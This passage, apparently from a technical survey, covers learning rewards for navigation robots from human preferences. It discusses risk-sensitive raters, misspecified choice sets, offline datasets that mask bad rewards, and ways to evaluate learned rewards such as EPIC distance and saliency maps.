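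Tung and colleagues tested this in simulated corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces. For each of seven robot actions, they simulated 50 possible continuations and recorded five features, including clearance, progress and collisions. Artificial raters then compared the actions. Some raters weighed risks by probability, and others followed one of the two risk-sensitive profiles. One learner assumed that raters weighed risks by probability, while the other fitted the reward and the raters' attitude to risk together.

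Each learner did better with the raters it was designed for. With risk-sensitive raters, the ordinary learner's regret stayed higher as the number of labels grew, while the risk-aware learner kept improving. With ordinary raters, the ordinary learner did better, probably because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

This navigation result is preliminary and involved no human raters. A learner that uses the same formula as the artificial raters has an advantage, and real people may follow neither formula. The study also treats a rater's attitude to risk as a preference the robot should satisfy. An operator could reasonably want a robot to be as cautious as the people around it, or to use the actual probabilities instead.

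### Options the rater never had

A choice is informative only if the learner knows what else the person could have chosen. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

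Freedman and colleagues measured the effect on four simulated grids with lava. An artificial person chose the best route from one set of options, and the robot learned a reward on the assumption that the person had chosen from another. Regret here is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options:

| Was the best route available to the person? | Set the robot assumed | Average regret |
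|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Partly different | 2.059 |

Negative regret means that the wrong assumption happened to help. The median was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The average in the last row depends heavily on a few very bad trials. The worst of the 24 trials had a regret of 24.7, which alone accounts for half the average. The worst cases can arise when the person's choice is the poorest option in the set the robot assumes, because the robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants.

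Something similar could happen with CHOP's candidate paths, two of which are rotated copies of the recorded one. Suppose someone is standing in front of the robot, and the costs are 5 for brushing past her, 3 for driving over the lawn, 8 for entering the road and 1 for slowing down. Rotating a path changes its direction but not its length, so the recorded path and its copies offer the first three options but not slowing down. The annotator chooses the lawn. A learning algorithm that treats slowing down as one of the available options would then infer that people prefer crossing a lawn to slowing down.

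The Bradley-Terry model avoids this error if the program applies it only to the two paths the annotator saw. CHOP instead trains the policy to reproduce the winning path, which in effect treats that path as the best one available. Its annotators could also click on a new target or tell the robot to stop, which reduces the problem. But slowing down is an option only if an annotator's click produces a shorter path.

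A rotated copy also starts at an angle to the robot's heading, so a car-like robot can't drive it. If the learner's set includes only paths the robot can drive, it only partly overlaps the annotator's set, as in the last row of the table.

HALO has a related problem because its formula assumes that the driver preferred the recorded action to 24 others. The driver, who was steering with a joystick, may not have considered most of them.

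Researchers disagree about whether to assume too many options or too few when they don't know which ones the person had. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set, since that helped slightly when the person could have chosen the best route. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one. In their example, someone tries to make a robot arm carry coffee upright but can't avoid spilling some. If the robot assumes that the person could have made any movement, it may learn that spilling is the aim. If it compares the attempt only with similar or simpler movements, most of which spill more, it can learn that the cup should stay upright.

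Jonnavittula and Losey consider a person who always makes the best choice they can. They prove that a robot that assumes the person had too many options can at worst become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few can at worst learn nothing. Which assumption is better depends partly on the person's skill. A large set of options suits an expert who could have demonstrated the best path, and a small one is safer for a beginner. For annotated images, researchers can avoid much of the guesswork about options by including slower paths and letting people reject every path offered.

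### Recordings that hide a bad reward

A bad reward can escape notice if the policy would have driven well without it, as often happened when Shin and colleagues trained policies with meaningless rewards. Five of their 17 tasks show how much the effect varied. The constant reward is the average of the true rewards in each dataset:

| Task | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random actions |
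|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | **104.4** | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Medium maze | **134.6** | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Merging traffic, random recordings | **160.3** | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |
| Two-legged runner, average recordings | **4,096** | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| One-legged hopper, average recordings | 1,152 | **1,193** | 964 | 18 |

The runner kept 97% of its score with a constant reward, and the hopper did slightly better with one. The reward mattered a lot in the two mazes, which are the navigation tasks, because their recordings showed a ball travelling to random places, and imitating those recordings would not take the ball to the required goal. Shin and colleagues kept only five of the 17 tasks for their main tests of learned rewards.

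These scores come from an algorithm called advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to better returns. Its weight for each action is

e^((return − expected return)/β)

where β controls how strongly better returns count. If every reward is zero, both returns are zero and every action has a weight of e⁰ = 1. The policy then simply imitates the recordings, which is enough if the people who made them drove well.

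A constant reward can contain useful information by accident. Suppose two recorded trips from the same crossing reach the goal in 40 and 60 steps. With a reward of −0.1 per step and no discounting, their returns are −4 and −6. If the expected return is −5 and β is 1, the weights are e¹ = 2.72 and e⁻¹ = 0.37, so the faster trip counts about seven times as much. With +0.1 per step, the slower trip would count about seven times as much instead. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine this constant, so a learned reward could make the robot move faster or slower for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgement.

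A stronger test of a learned reward is whether it can produce behaviour that differs from the recordings. In one of Shin and colleagues' mazes, the supervisor wanted the agent to keep out of a region in the middle. After 25 comparisons, the policy took a longer route around it. A delivery company could similarly use recordings of people driving past doorways to test whether a learned reward makes the robot keep away from doorways.

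### Comparing the rewards themselves

*EPIC* measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. It first removes differences in scale and potential-based bonuses, which cannot change the best policy. This distance depends on which situations the researcher uses for the comparison.

Tien and colleagues measured how far a small and a large reward network were from the true reward. On the training data, the large network was closer (0.210 against 0.233). On the behaviour of policies trained with the learned rewards, it was farther away (0.707 against 0.598). An engineer who checked only the training data would have picked the network that was less accurate on the trained policies' behaviour.

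A larger EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one doesn't always mean a worse policy. In one of McKinney and colleagues' small grids, the learned rewards moved farther from the true reward as training continued, but new policies trained on them did about as well as before. Measuring this distance also requires the true reward, which nobody has for a delivery robot.

A *saliency map* shows which inputs most affect a network's output when changed slightly, and making one doesn't require the true reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used these maps to examine rewards learned in simple grids and Atari games. In one grid, the learned reward closely matched the true one on the training data, but the map suggested that the network had learned a different rule. On other data, the network's rewards were badly wrong.

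A saliency map of a navigation network could show that the reward for a path depends on a pedestrian's shadow instead of the pedestrian. It would be less useful for finding a penalty of the wrong size, since the network can respond to the right object and still give too small a penalty for hitting it.

Engineers can also compare several learned rewards and ask people about the cases where the rewards differ. Shin and colleagues tested this in their two mazes, with a program answering the questions. After 10 to 15 comparisons chosen this way, policies reached 93.5% and 86.4% of the performance possible with the true reward, on a scale where random actions score zero. Policies trained with randomly chosen comparisons reached 78.2% and 71.6%. The method did worse than random questions in the traffic task, and each score is an average of only three training runs.
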